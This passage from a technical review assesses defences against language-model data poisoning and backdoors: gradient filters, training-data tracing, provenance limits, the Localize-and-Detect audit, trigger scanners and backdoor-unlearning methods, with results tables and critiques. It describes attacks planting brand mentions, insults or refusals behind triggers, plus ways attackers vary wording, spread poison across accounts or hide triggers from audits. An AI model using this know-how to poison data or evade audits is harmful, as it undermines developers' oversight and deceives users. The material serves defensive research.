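H is near 0 when almost all of the change lies in one direction and reaches 1 when the change is spread evenly over all k directions. Zhao and colleagues expect a poisoned example to score high because the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and planted output from it. They plot the distribution of scores for the whole dataset, look for two peaks, and delete every example that scores above the low point between them.

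GradSentry was tested on Llama-2-7B, with training data that was 10% poison, against two older filters that cluster similar examples. The table gives the range of results over four attacks on WebQA, a set of short factual questions. Precision can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Filter | Recall | F1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSentry | 100% | 70–73% | 54–58% |
| GraCeFul (clusters gradients) | 89–90% | 94–95% | about 100% |
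| CUBE (clusters internal states) | 100% | 49–53% | 33–36% |

These attacks had a success rate of zero on models trained on the filtered data, whichever of the three filters was used, even though GraCeFul left in a tenth of the poison. GradSentry errs toward deleting too much, but accuracy was at most 1.7 points below that of the unfiltered model.

These results are the best in this section for language models, but the test was easy. Every attack planted the same misleading ending in the answers, which is far cruder than AutoPoison's brand mentions. The amount of poison also made the attacks easier to detect. On WebQA, GradSentry deleted 8% to 10% of the clean examples. At that rate, in a dataset of 100,000 examples with 100 poisoned, it would delete roughly 8,000 to 10,000 clean ones. With so little poison, there would probably be no second hump either, and the method would then fall back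 on a fixed threshold. Zhao and colleagues claim that it works down to 1% poison, ten times the share in that example.

Speed is less of a problem. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example for a 7-billion-parameter model, scoring 100,000 examples would take between half an hour and an hour and a half.

*TraceGuard* (2026), which tests a filter for captioned images, reports an average recall of 98.4% on 19 poisoned datasets covering many attacks, with 5.4% of the clean data lost. Three rival filters averaged between 7% and 47% recall. The filter relies on relationships within captioned-image data, so these figures may not hold for plain text.

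### Tracing a bad answer back to its source

Gradients can also be used to trace a model's behavior back to the training examples that taught it. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, planted 250 backdoor examples in a training set of 5,000 and fine-tuned three models on it. Given a bad answer, their method records the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and the direction that state would have to move for the model to begin that answer. It then ranks the training examples by how closely the same measurements for each example match those for the bad answer. Of the 250 top-ranked examples, between 99.7% and 99.9% were poisoned.

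Influence functions, an older technique that estimates how each training example affected an output, did no better than chance on the same task. Of the 250 examples they ranked highest, 4% to 6% were poisoned, compared with 5% of the whole dataset. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) had found that they detected backdoor data well when there was a single trigger but much less well when there were several, so their accuracy seems to depend heavily on the setup. In both papers, methods that used the model's internal states were more accurate.

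Tracing starts from a bad answer, and a backdoor produces none until somebody uses the trigger. Tracing is therefore better suited to advertising or refusals that appear without a trigger, since a user could report the bad answer. The developer also has to train the model before tracing anything, so tracing helps clean up the data for the next training run.

A developer can start from examples of a behaviour it fears instead of waiting for a complaint. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, scored all 939,343 examples in an instruction-tuning dataset by how closely their gradients matched those of a collection of unsafe answers. This took about an hour on eight high-end graphics processors. They then deleted the top 20% and trained several models on the rest. This cut the success rate of an automated jailbreaking attack by up to 22% and helped more than filtering with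 a model judge.

No attacker had planted anything in that dataset, so the experiment could not measure recall. The paper's closest equivalent to a planted-poison check uses 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. When one example of each kind was picked at random, the insecure one scored higher 87% of the time for one model and 60% for another, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. Most of the researchers work for DatologyAI, a data-curation company, so an independent test would be useful. The method is also worth testing on planted brands, starting with a collection of answers that promote products.

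### What provenance and source limits add

A provenance record shows where each example came from and when. It lets a developer combine weak evidence from many examples, though it doesn't detect poison by itself. Suppose the 100,000 examples in the base-rate calculation came from 1,000 contributors with 100 each, and one contributor wrote all the poison. The filter would flag about 90 of the attacker's examples and about one from each of the other contributors. If false alarms fell at random, the chance of an honest contributor getting ten or more would be less than one in ten million. Counting flags per contributor would therefore almost certainly identify the attacker, even though the filter's precision on single examples was only 8%.

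In practice, false alarms are not random. Someone who writes in an unusual style or a second language may be flagged often, so a person should review the flagged examples before the developer excludes anyone. The attacker can also respond by opening 100 accounts and hiding one poisoned example among 99 good ones in each. Each account would then average about 1.9 flags, compared with 1 for an honest account, and most would escape notice.

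Limits on each source make that response harder. If the developer accepts at most ten examples from each contributor, planting 100 takes at least ten accounts, and identity checks make each account harder to get. Limiting a source's share of the data may help against some attacks even when the number of poisoned examples is large. The effect that Draganov and colleagues studied depended on the share of poison in the training set, so clean data from other sources weakened it.

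Neither measure offers much protection against poison on other people's websites. The comments in Graf and colleagues' simulation sit on thousands of unrelated pages, and a record of the web address would point to the site's innocent owner. Some developers use a language model to rewrite text as training data. In Graf and colleagues' tests, such rewriting removed nonsense-based poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

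After an attack, a developer who has traced one bad example to its source can also use provenance records to find what else came from that source and which models trained on it. Testers could check this tracing the same way they check a filter, by planting poison under invented contributor accounts and counting how many of those accounts the developer finds.

### Recommendations and documented practice

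The filters behind Dolma 3 are documented practice, but they are meant to improve text quality. For security, the sources mostly offer recommendations. The NIST catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues describes publishing hashes so that downloaders can detect altered files. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places data cleaning and provenance tracking at the start of a model's development, and lists provenance among the directions that still need research. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with checks on whole datasets and audits of the trained model. Li and colleagues' survey of fine-tuning security supports such combinations because it found that defences at one stage rarely worked against attacks at another.

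A company could go further and refuse to use a dataset or release a model until its filter had passed a planted-poison test. These studies tested methods and did not examine company practice, so they don't show whether any developer has such a rule. Finding out would require searching developers' system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models) and guidance from bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and OWASP, a software-security foundation.

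## Auditing a trained model for planted content with Localize-and-Detect

An audit starts from the finished model, so it doesn't need the training data that a filter requires. People deciding whether to trust a model often don't have that data. A company that downloads a fine-tuned model from a public hub, for example, usually gets only the weights. Even a developer who filtered the data may want to check whether enough poison got through to affect the model.

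Sun and colleagues designed Localize-and-Detect in October 2026 for the trigger-free, task-level poisoning in *PoisonForge*. The auditor can query the fine-tuned model and its base model, but doesn't know which task the attacker chose or what they planted. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's answers on many tasks, so simply comparing the two models is not enough. Stage A therefore picks out the tasks where the models differ most, and Stage B looks for planted content in the answers on those tasks.

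### Stage A: finding the task

The auditor starts with a list of 141 candidate tasks and up to 30 prompts for each. The base model writes an answer to every prompt. The auditor gives the base model and the trained model the same prompt and answer, and records the probability that each assigns to every possible next token at each point in the answer. Where the base model wrote an ordinary word, a poisoned model may assign a higher probability to the planted one.

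The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. If P comes from the fine-tuned model and Q from the base model, it is

$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the sum over all tokens t of P(t) log(P(t)/M(t)), and likewise for Q. The result is 0 when the models agree exactly and log 2 (about 0.69 in natural logarithms) when they have no likely token in common. Suppose the base model gives "Guatemala" a probability of 1% at some point and the fine-tuned model gives it 60%. Treating all other tokens as a single alternative, the divergence is about 0.25.

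The Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and Q would be infinite if the base model gave zero probability to a token that the fine-tuned model might use. Averaging P and Q in M avoids this. This helps in practice because many commercial services return only the few most likely tokens, and the auditor has to count the others as zero. Stage A worked as well with the top five tokens and one figure for the rest as it did with the full probabilities. But the service must return probabilities for text that the auditor supplies, and some do not.

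Stage A combines the divergences into one score per task and keeps the three tasks with the highest scores.

### Stage B: finding the content

Both models now write three answers to each of 30 prompts on each shortlisted task, which gives 90 answers per model. The auditor lists every string of one to six words that recurs in the fine-tuned model's answers, and drops any string that the base model used even once. The string must also contain a meaningful word that is new, meaning that it appears neither in the prompt nor in any of the base model's answers. The score for the task is the coverage of the most common remaining string:

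$$S_B = \max_c \frac{\text{fine-tuned model's answers containing } c}{\text{all of its answers on the task}}$$

The audit flags a task if this score reaches 0.60, or 54 of 90 answers. If more than one task reaches that threshold, the audit reports the one with the highest score.

Suppose the base model never mentions a particular kettle company. If 59 of the fine-tuned model's 90 answers name the company, the coverage is 0.66 and the audit flags the task. If 36 answers name it, the coverage is 0.40 and the model passes, although an advertiser would still benefit from that many mentions.

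The audit removes every string that the base model used even once. It missed an attack that put birds into 92% of one poisoned model's poems because the base model sometimes wrote about birds too. If a base model uses a word in only 2% of its answers, the chance that at least one of 90 answers contains it is about 84%, assuming the answers are independent. The audit could therefore miss planted content that was already slightly common, even if fine-tuning made it nearly universal. Comparing how often each model uses a string would catch these attacks, but it would require another threshold.

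However, some comparison with the base model is essential. Without it, Stage B detected 107 of 108 poisoned models but also flagged at least one task on 28 of 30 clean ones.

### Results on 216 poisoned models

Sun and colleagues poisoned 108 versions of Llama-3.1-8B and 108 of Qwen2.5-7B. Each set covers three tasks (poems, lines of dialogue and long stories) and four kinds of planted content, with 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples alongside 1,000 clean ones. The attacker plants a fixed word, a sentence, or any member of a category. An attack counts as successful if the content appears in at least 60% of answers on the target task.

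| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models | 108 | 108 |
| Target task among Stage A's top three | 73 | 81 |
| Detected by Stage B when given the target task | 64 | 68 |
| Full audit names the right task | 56 | 61 |
| Full audit names a wrong task | 1 | 20 |
| Full audit calls the model clean | 51 | 27 |
| Successful attacks | 53 | 49 |
| Successful attacks detected by Stage B when given the task | 49 | 46 |

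The full audit identified the right task for 117 of the 216 models, or 54%. This rate understates how well the audit worked, because more than half of the attacks did not reach the 60% mark. Of the 53 successful attacks on Llama, the audit traced 45 to the right task.

Random guessing would put the target task in the top three for about two models in 108, so Stage A is clearly detecting the poison. But it ranked the target first for only 12 Llama models. On all the others, it ranked one of two question-writing tasks first, and these also rank high on clean models, so the audit needs a shortlist.

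The high detection rate for successful attacks follows partly from the definitions. An attack succeeds when the planted content appears in 60% of answers, and Stage B flags a string that appears in 60% of answers. If the planted content includes a word that is new to the task, that word appears in at least as many answers as the planted content does, so Stage B must flag it whenever the attack succeeds. Stage B detected all 35 such attacks on Llama. Successful attacks that plant a category are harder to detect because the mentions are spread over several words, and Stage B detected 13 of 15.

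Of the 17 category models that Stage B detected, 12 crossed the threshold only through incidental words. For example, one model was poisoned to put Central American countries in its poems. It named a country in 52% of them, but Stage B flagged it because 74% contained the word "shiny", which occurred in three of the ten poisoned poems.

This helps the auditor, but it also raises a doubt about the controls. The matched clean models were trained on the dataset's original answers, whereas a language model wrote the poisoned ones. A fairer control would be trained on machine-written answers with nothing planted. Without it, the experiments don't show how often Stage B would flag a harmless model that had merely learned words another model uses often.

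The threshold could probably be lower. At 0.50, the number of Llama models traced to the right task would rise from 56 to 65, still with one false alarm among the 30 main clean models. Doubling the answer limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens raised Stage B's detections on Llama from 64 to 69, mostly on long stories, but also doubled generation time.

### False alarms on clean models

When Sun and colleagues chose the tasks in advance, Stage B flagged none of 430 task checks on 30 clean models. The full audit, which looks at the tasks that have changed most, flagged one of the 30 models in all three repeats because it had learned to write "make sure" in its dialogue summaries. In another set of 48 clean models, each trained on a different extra task, the audit flagged one or two per repeat. One flagged model used the word "record" in almost every answer on a task from its training data. Six models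 trained on ordinary chat data passed.

These rates may be slightly too low, because Sun and colleagues wrote two of the string rules after studying false alarms on the same clean models. The estimates are also imprecise, since one false alarm in 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%.

If the false-positive rate is about 3%, most alarms will be false when poisoning is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 fine-tuned models carry a successful attack. At the detection rate for Llama, the audit would trace eight or nine of them and flag about 33 clean models, so roughly one alarm in five would be real. Somebody would still have to examine only about 40 models closely instead of 1,000.

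The shortlist reduces the number of clean models flagged. When Sun and colleagues ran Stage B on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned Llama models. Searching more tasks makes it much more likely that a harmless new behavior will cross the threshold on at least one. With the shortlist, an audit takes about 13 minutes on one high-end graphics processor if the base model's answers are already stored, compared with about 6.5 hours for all the tasks.

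### Other training methods, tasks and attackers

The audit works at least as well on full fine-tuning as on LoRA. In fully fine-tuned Llama models, it traced 15 of 16 successful attacks that planted people's names and all 22 that planted animals, places or years. It flagged none of the 18 clean models trained the same way.

Paraphrased instructions are a more realistic test, since an outside auditor doesn't know how the attacker worded the training examples. With them, the audit traced 34 Llama models to the right task, down from 55, mainly because the attacks became weaker. Even so, the audit missed 11 of the 36 attacks that still worked.

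Sun and colleagues also tried Stage A alone on two published attacks. The first, Virtual Prompt Injection, targets a type of request. Stage A ranked the poisoned type first among 47 for all four models tested, and first among 14 for six of seven others. The second attack edits a model's weights so that prompts about a concept trigger the planted behaviour. Stage A ranked the target concept in the top three of 33 for seven of eight models. Both results suggest that Stage A can find more than planted words, but nobody has shown how Stage B would perform on these attacks.

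The most worrying result is the audit's poor performance on 16 older models that *PoisonForge* had poisoned on two other tasks, summarizing texts and explaining health facts. Each model's training data had only ten poisoned examples, with one or three mentions per example instead of five. Stage A shortlisted the target task for just one model. Six of the attacks succeeded, and the full audit traced one of them. It named a wrong task for six models. Sixteen models are too few to estimate a miss rate, but this was the only test of the whole audit on target tasks outside the main three.

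An attacker who knows about the audit can vary the wording of the planted content so that no single string is common. Sun and colleagues trained 12 models this way. The attack still reached a 60% success rate in only two, and the audit caught both. In an earlier trial with three models, two attacks stayed successful, and the audit missed one of them. Across both trials, the audit missed one of four successful attacks, so it is unclear how well it would work against a determined attacker.

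### What the audit assumes

The target task has to be on the auditor's list. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. In the other eight, it identified the wrong task but still found all or part of the planted content, because the poison had leaked. A medical chatbot's developer would need a list that covers medical questions in some detail, and would have to guess which ones an attacker might target.

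A shortlist of three can also be too short when the clean training data covers many tasks. Sun and colleagues retrained 12 poisoned models with more varied clean data. The audit traced 8 of the 12 when the data covered 20 tasks, 2 when it covered 40, and 1 when it covered 100, although most of the attacks still worked. Extending the shortlist to ten raised the number to 8 with both 40 and 100 tasks. With 20 tasks, however, the longer list gave five wrong answers and flagged one of three clean models. An outside auditor doesn't know how many tasks a model was trained on, so has no sure way to choose the shortlist's length. Real instruction sets can be far more varied than these, so this limit is more serious than the missed weak attacks. When ordinary chat data replaced the 20 tasks, the audit again traced 8 of 12.

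Comparing the fine-tuned model's hidden states with the base model's, which requires access to the model's internals, put the target task in the top three for only 25 of the 108 Llama models, compared with 73 for Stage A. Comparing them with the hidden states of clean fine-tuned models put it there for all 108, but the auditor would need a clean model trained on the task the attacker had chosen.

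The auditor also needs the base model, and it has to be clean. Content that an attacker planted in pretraining would appear in both models' answers, and Stage B would discard it as normal. If the exact base model is unavailable, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) may help. It trains any trusted public model to copy the suspect's internal states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Prompts on which the copy still differs from the suspect may be close to a hidden behaviour. The method ranked 518 groups of test prompts and scored 0.62 to 0.78 on four planted backdoors, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A random order scored 0.18 to 0.31. A few groups close to the triggers, which the researchers had requested by hand, helped the method.

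The detection threshold lets weak poisoning through by design. In the AutoPoison tests, the strongest result was a brand name in around 6% of answers, or about five answers in 90. Lowering the threshold enough to catch this would also flag harmless strings, which reached 49% coverage on clean models. None of the 216 models had planted refusals. A fixed apology might stand out as a new string, but refusals written separately for each question might share too few words to be detected.

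### Audits for backdoors with a trigger

Localize-and-Detect depends on the planted behaviour appearing in answers to ordinary prompts, so it would normally miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. Finding such a backdoor requires an audit that looks for the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner built on three observations. Backdoored models tend to repeat pieces of their poisoned training data when prompted in the right way. A trigger changes how the model distributes its attention and makes its output more predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour. The scanner collects text that the model has memorized, then ranks the strings in it as possible triggers.

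Microsoft warns that the scanner works best when the backdoor produces one fixed response. For backdoors that produce varied insecure code, the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most of six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. When Sun and colleagues ran the scanner on four models with triggers, it flagged two. It flagged none of 18 models with task-level poisoning, which have no trigger to find, but the text it extracted from each of them contained fragments of the planted content. Searching that text for planted content instead of triggers could usefully add to an audit, since it wouldn't require a list of tasks.

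Other audits compare the weights of the two models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that this comparison can often put part of the trigger at the top of a list of tens of thousands of tokens, without running the suspect model. An attacker who knows the method and controls the training can hide the trigger from it without weakening the backdoor.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares audits based on weights, internal states and outputs on the same set of backdoors. The best method, which used weights, ranked a word describing the planted behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. This measure is for comparing methods, since a real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for. Some changes to the training hid backdoors from the output and internal-state methods, and other changes hid them from the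 weight methods, so no single method withstood both. However, these evasions require control of the training, which someone who only contributes data does not have.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models. A high rank therefore shows that a model has learned to recognise a phrase, but the auditor still has to test whether the phrase changes the model's behaviour.

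### Acting on a positive result

A positive result from Localize-and-Detect gives the developer a task and a list of strings. The developer's first step is to search the training data for those strings. If a string such as "record" comes from hundreds of harmless examples by trusted contributors, the alarm is probably false. If it comes from a few examples by one unknown contributor, the developer can trace that contributor's other examples through provenance records.

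The full audit's top suggestion was exactly right for only 12 of the 72 Llama models with a fixed word or sentence, but part of a sentence is usually enough for a search. Even a search for "shiny" would have found three of the ten poisoned poems and none of the 1,000 clean examples. The search should cover the whole dataset, because the audit sometimes finds the right string on the wrong task.

A real difference between the models doesn't prove an attack. The method of Haselhorst and colleagues also ranked prompts on sensitive political topics well above chance for an ordinary Qwen2.5 model, possibly because of its developer's own choices. Strange behavior may also come from a careless but honest contributor. The developer may want to remove it in either case, but should find its source before accusing anyone.

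Once the developer has removed the bad examples, retraining from the base model is safest. Training the poisoned model further is less certain to work. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in Anthropic's tests. The audit flagged none of the 24 matched clean models that were fully fine-tuned, which gives some idea of what to expect from a clean retrain. A company that downloaded the model without its training data can't retrain it this way, and would do better to go back to the base model or find another supplier.

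Running the same audit again is a poor check on the new model. If the search found 40 of 50 poisoned examples, ten would remain, and with ten poisoned examples Stage B detected only 15 of 36 Llama models. The developer now knows what to look for, though, so they can count how often the new model uses the planted content on the affected task. If the base model never uses it and the new model uses it in 10 of 90 answers, some of the poison is probably still in the data, even though the new model would pass the audit.

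## Training a model to drop planted behaviour with MB-Defense

MB-Defense is for a developer who can't rule out a backdoor even though filters and audits have found nothing. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose that the developer plant harmless backdoors in the model, then train it to ignore them. They expect this training to remove the attacker's backdoor too.

Whether removing the developer's backdoors also removes the attacker's depends on how the model stores them. If it learns each trigger separately, the attacker's will remain. But it may learn something more general, such as a tendency to abandon its normal answer whenever the prompt contains something odd. Training away that tendency would disable every backdoor that relies on it.

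### Planting the harmless backdoors

The first stage takes place during ordinary instruction tuning. The developer replaces a small share of the training examples, some of which may already be poisoned. Each replacement has a short nonsense token in its instruction and a string of unrelated words as its response. Kim and Lee used four tokens, each with its own word string. They put each token in 520 examples, or 1% of the 52,000 in the Alpaca dataset, for a total of 2,080.

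The responses need to be nonsense. When Kim and Lee tried normal sentences instead, the attacker's toxic replies still appeared in 17% to 80% of triggered answers from Llama2-7B. The model also answered only 22% to 35% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 58% for an unpoisoned model. Kim and Lee suggest that suppressing normal sentences also suppresses part of the model's ordinary writing.

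### Training them away

The second stage uses 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to check by hand. For each instruction x with clean response y, the developer makes a version x_d containing one of the planted tokens, whose planted response is y_d. The model then trains for up to five more epochs on the loss

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[CE(x,y) - \lambda R\right], \qquad R = \log \sigma(u), \qquad u = \frac{p(y \mid x_d)}{p(y_d \mid x_d)}$$

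CE, the usual training loss on the clean pair, preserves the model's ability to follow instructions. For a prompt that contains the token, u is the model's probability p of giving the clean response divided by that of giving the planted one. R should rise with u. The constant λ sets the weight of R and was 0.1 in the main tests.

The printed formula for R looks wrong. DPO, the preference-training method in PoisonBench, applies σ to logarithms of probability ratios, but this formula applies it to the ratio u itself. The table shows how strongly R pushes the model to raise log u under each version of the formula.

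| Ratio u (clean response to planted response) | Push as printed, u·σ(−u) | Push with the logarithm, 1/(1+u) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.001 |

At the start of the second stage, u is tiny because the model has just learned to give the planted response. The loss with the logarithm has its strongest effect at this point, while the printed loss has almost none. Training with the loss exactly as printed would be little more than fine-tuning on 128 clean examples. Kim and Lee printed the same formula in the peer-reviewed conference version of July 2026.

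The results suggest that the experiments used something else. Raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the success of one toxic attack from 7.1% to 0.5% and of another from 5.4% to 0.9%, so R seems to have had some effect. The code may take the logarithm, or average probabilities over tokens, which would keep u closer to 1. Anyone who wants to use the method can check this in the released code. A run with λ set to zero would show how much R contributes, but Kim and Lee do not report one.

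### Results against toxic replies and refusals

In the tests, the attacker poisoned 20% of the dataset, or about 10,400 examples, five times as many as the developer planted. The tests used four kinds of trigger: a rare token, an inserted sentence, an unusual sentence structure, and the style of an instruction rewritten by GPT-4o. Each trigger made the model either insult the user while still answering, or refuse with one of five stock messages. GPT-4o judged the answers to 218 test instructions, so one answer changes the result by about half a percentage point.

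Kim and Lee compared MB-Defense with three older defences. The first fine-tunes the poisoned model on the same 128 clean examples. ONION deletes words from the user's prompt if the prompt reads more naturally without them. Fine-mixing replaces half of the poisoned model's weights with those of a clean model and then fine-tunes the mixed model, so the developer must already have a clean model. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the four triggers.

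| | Toxic, Llama2-7B | Toxic, Qwen3-8B | Refusal, Llama2-7B | Refusal, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned model | 0–1.4% | 0–0.5% | 0.9–33.0% | 1.4–8.7% |
| Poisoned, no defence | 83.5–96.3% | 48.6–87.6% | 86.7–87.6% | 35.8–88.5% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 1.8–94.5% | 7.3–79.8% | 50.5–87.6% | 1.4–87.2% |
| ONION | 29.4–86.6% | 31.8–83.4% | 45.0–88.5% | 55.0–93.6% |
| Fine-mixing | 0.5–80.3% | 0–59.6% | 27.5–83.0% | 0.5–73.4% |
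| MB-Defense | 0–0.9% | 0–0.5% | 1.8–3.7% | 0–1.8% |

Each of the older defences worked against some triggers and failed against others, while MB-Defense brought the success rate of every attack below 4%. It did equally well on two smaller models, and when the trigger was an ordinary polite phrase. In that case, the success rate on Llama2-7B fell from 83.5% to zero for toxic replies and from 89.4% to 1.4% for refusals.

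The defended Qwen3-8B models answered fewer ordinary instructions correctly than the unpoisoned model. In the toxic tests they got 76.6% to 81.2% right, compared with 90.4%. Kim and Lee write that the defence restores up to 98% of the unpoisoned model's performance, but that is the best of the eight Qwen3-8B results, and most are between 85% and 90%. The loss was smaller on Llama2-7B, where accuracy in the toxic tests fell from 57.8% to between 51.4% and 54.6%.

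The poison caused part of this loss, because the undefended Qwen3-8B models scored only 78.0% to 84.9%. To measure how much the defence alone lowers accuracy, a tester would have to apply it to a clean dataset, which the paper does not do. This effect matters to most developers, since they would use MB-Defense without knowing whether anyone had attacked them. The accuracy figures may also contain a copying error. For three of the four triggers, the defended Qwen3-8B has exactly the same accuracy in the toxic and refusal tests, although these should be different models.

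### An unpoisoned model that refuses a third of the time

The unpoisoned Llama2-7B refused 33.0% of the instructions rewritten into the unusual sentence structure, but at most 5.5% with any of the other three triggers. The rewriting itself probably caused the difference. In the paper's example, it turns a question about a car's average speed into a garbled statement with no question in it. A model could reasonably reply that it can't help with such a request, but the judge may still count that reply as a refusal.

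The poisoned model refused 87.2% of the same instructions, so the poison accounts for about 54 percentage points. Without a clean model for comparison, a tester would have attributed all of the refusals to the poison. Testers also have to measure the baseline refusal rate separately for each model. On the same kind of rewritten instruction, the unpoisoned Qwen3-8B refused 8.7% of the time and the much smaller Llama3.2-1B refused 1.4%.

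After MB-Defense, Llama2-7B refused only 1.8% of these instructions, far fewer than the unpoisoned model, so the defence did more than undo the attack. It trains the model to answer normally when a prompt looks odd, which may also discourage refusals unrelated to the poisoning. Some of those refusals may have been the right response to an unintelligible request. Kim and Lee did not test whether the defended models still refuse harmful requests, and a developer should check this before release.

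### The wrong number of triggers can strengthen the attack

Kim and Lee varied the number of planted triggers on Qwen3-1.7B. The table shows how often the attacker's trigger still produced toxic replies.

| Developer's triggers | Rare token | Inserted sentence | Sentence structure | GPT-4o style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.3% | 95.9% | 43.6% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 0% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
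| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 97.2% | 81.7% | 38.5% |

With six defensive triggers, the rare-token attack succeeded more than ten times as often as with no defence. With just one, the sentence-structure attack was almost certain to work. Kim and Lee think that too many triggers teach the model that anything odd in a prompt calls for a special response, which makes it more sensitive to the attacker's trigger. This doesn't explain why a single defensive trigger also helped the attacker.

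The defence also depends on the dose. On Llama2-7B, planting each token in 0.1% of the data instead of 1% stopped the rare-token attack, but the sentence-structure attack still succeeded 83% of the time. Kim and Lee chose the dose and λ by testing the defence against the same four attacks used in the main results. A real developer doesn't have the attacker's trigger and can't tune the defence this way, so the main results are probably somewhat optimistic.

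A developer could partly test the defence by planting one more backdoor as a stand-in for the attacker's and leaving it out of the second stage. If the stand-in still works afterwards, the defence has probably failed. If it no longer works, that is encouraging, but the attacker's backdoor may be of a different kind and harder to remove.

### Do different backdoors share a mechanism?

Kim and Lee looked for a shared mechanism inside Llama2-7B after the first stage, before they had removed anything. They recorded how each trigger changed the model's final internal state, then found the two directions that best described the changes due to the attacker's trigger. If U holds those two directions and Δ is the change due to one of the developer's triggers, the overlap is

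$$r = \frac{\|UU^\top \Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

An overlap of 1 means the developer's trigger moves the model entirely along the attacker's two directions, and 0 means it doesn't move the model along them at all. The average overlap was 0.30 for toxic attacks and 0.38 for refusals, whereas random directions gave less than about 0.001.

Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because any odd insertion might change the model in a similar way. Kim and Lee also tried replacing the attacker's token or sentence with a harmless one, or paraphrasing the instruction.

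| Attacker's trigger | Toxic: developer's trigger | Toxic: harmless change | Refusal: developer's trigger | Refusal: harmless change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Inserted sentence | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Sentence structure | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o style | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

For the two inserted triggers, a harmless insertion overlaps with the attack about as much as the developer's backdoor does, so the backdoor's overlap may show only that the model detects out-of-place text. The evidence for a shared mechanism is better for the other two triggers.

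The models' answers are more direct evidence. In Qwen3-8B, each of the developer's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's refusals, and the attacker's trigger occasionally produced the developer's nonsense. The model had evidently mixed up the backdoors to some degree.

Kim and Lee also measured the models' attention to the attacker's rare token in the refusal test. The average weight on the token fell from 0.37 before the defence to 0.28 after it in Llama2-7B, and from 0.48 to 0.43 in Qwen3-8B. The defended models still seem to detect the trigger but no longer act on it. If so, a little further poisoning might revive the backdoor, but Kim and Lee did not test this.

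Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested the idea independently in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They took models with eight backdoors each, trained each model to ignore one trigger, and checked whether the other seven still worked. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing either the backdoor that switched the model to German or those that changed upper and lower case also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Training on clean text alone had no such effect, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the result.

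Removing one backdoor also affected backdoors planted at other stages of training. In a model with two language-switching backdoors planted during pretraining, removing either one removed the other and weakened a lower-case backdoor planted later. This gives some hope of removing pretraining backdoors that survive clean post-training.

But two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence were almost unaffected when Bouger and colleagues removed the others. A planted link or shell command is more like a fixed sentence than a change of language, so it may be equally hard to remove this way. All eight triggers were also made up of three rare words, and the models may have just learned to ignore phrases of that form.

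### Other defences that plant a backdoor

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant a single backdoor with the same aim as the attacker's. In their main test, the attacker wanted the model to comply with harmful requests, so the defender planted a trigger that made it comply, then trained it to refuse such requests when that trigger appeared. The table compares this defence with others on Llama-3.1-8B by the share of triggered harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

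| Defence | Random string | Writing style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% |
| CROW | 76% | 91% | 77% |
| BEEAR | 8% | 59% | 16% |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% |

CROW, which had also done poorly in the AutoBackdoor tests, made almost no difference. BEEAR searches for an internal disturbance that brings out the harmful behaviour, then trains the model to stay safe despite it. It stopped most of the random-string attacks, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy backdoor left helpfulness about the same, and planting and removing it took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. These are single runs on 99 test prompts, but most of the gaps are too large to be noise.

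The method largely failed when the two backdoors produced different behaviour. Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user, while the attacker's backdoor again made it comply with harmful requests. Removing the dummy cut the attacker's success rate from 80% to 62% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 83% to 48% on Qwen2.5-7B, but had no effect on Mistral-7B.

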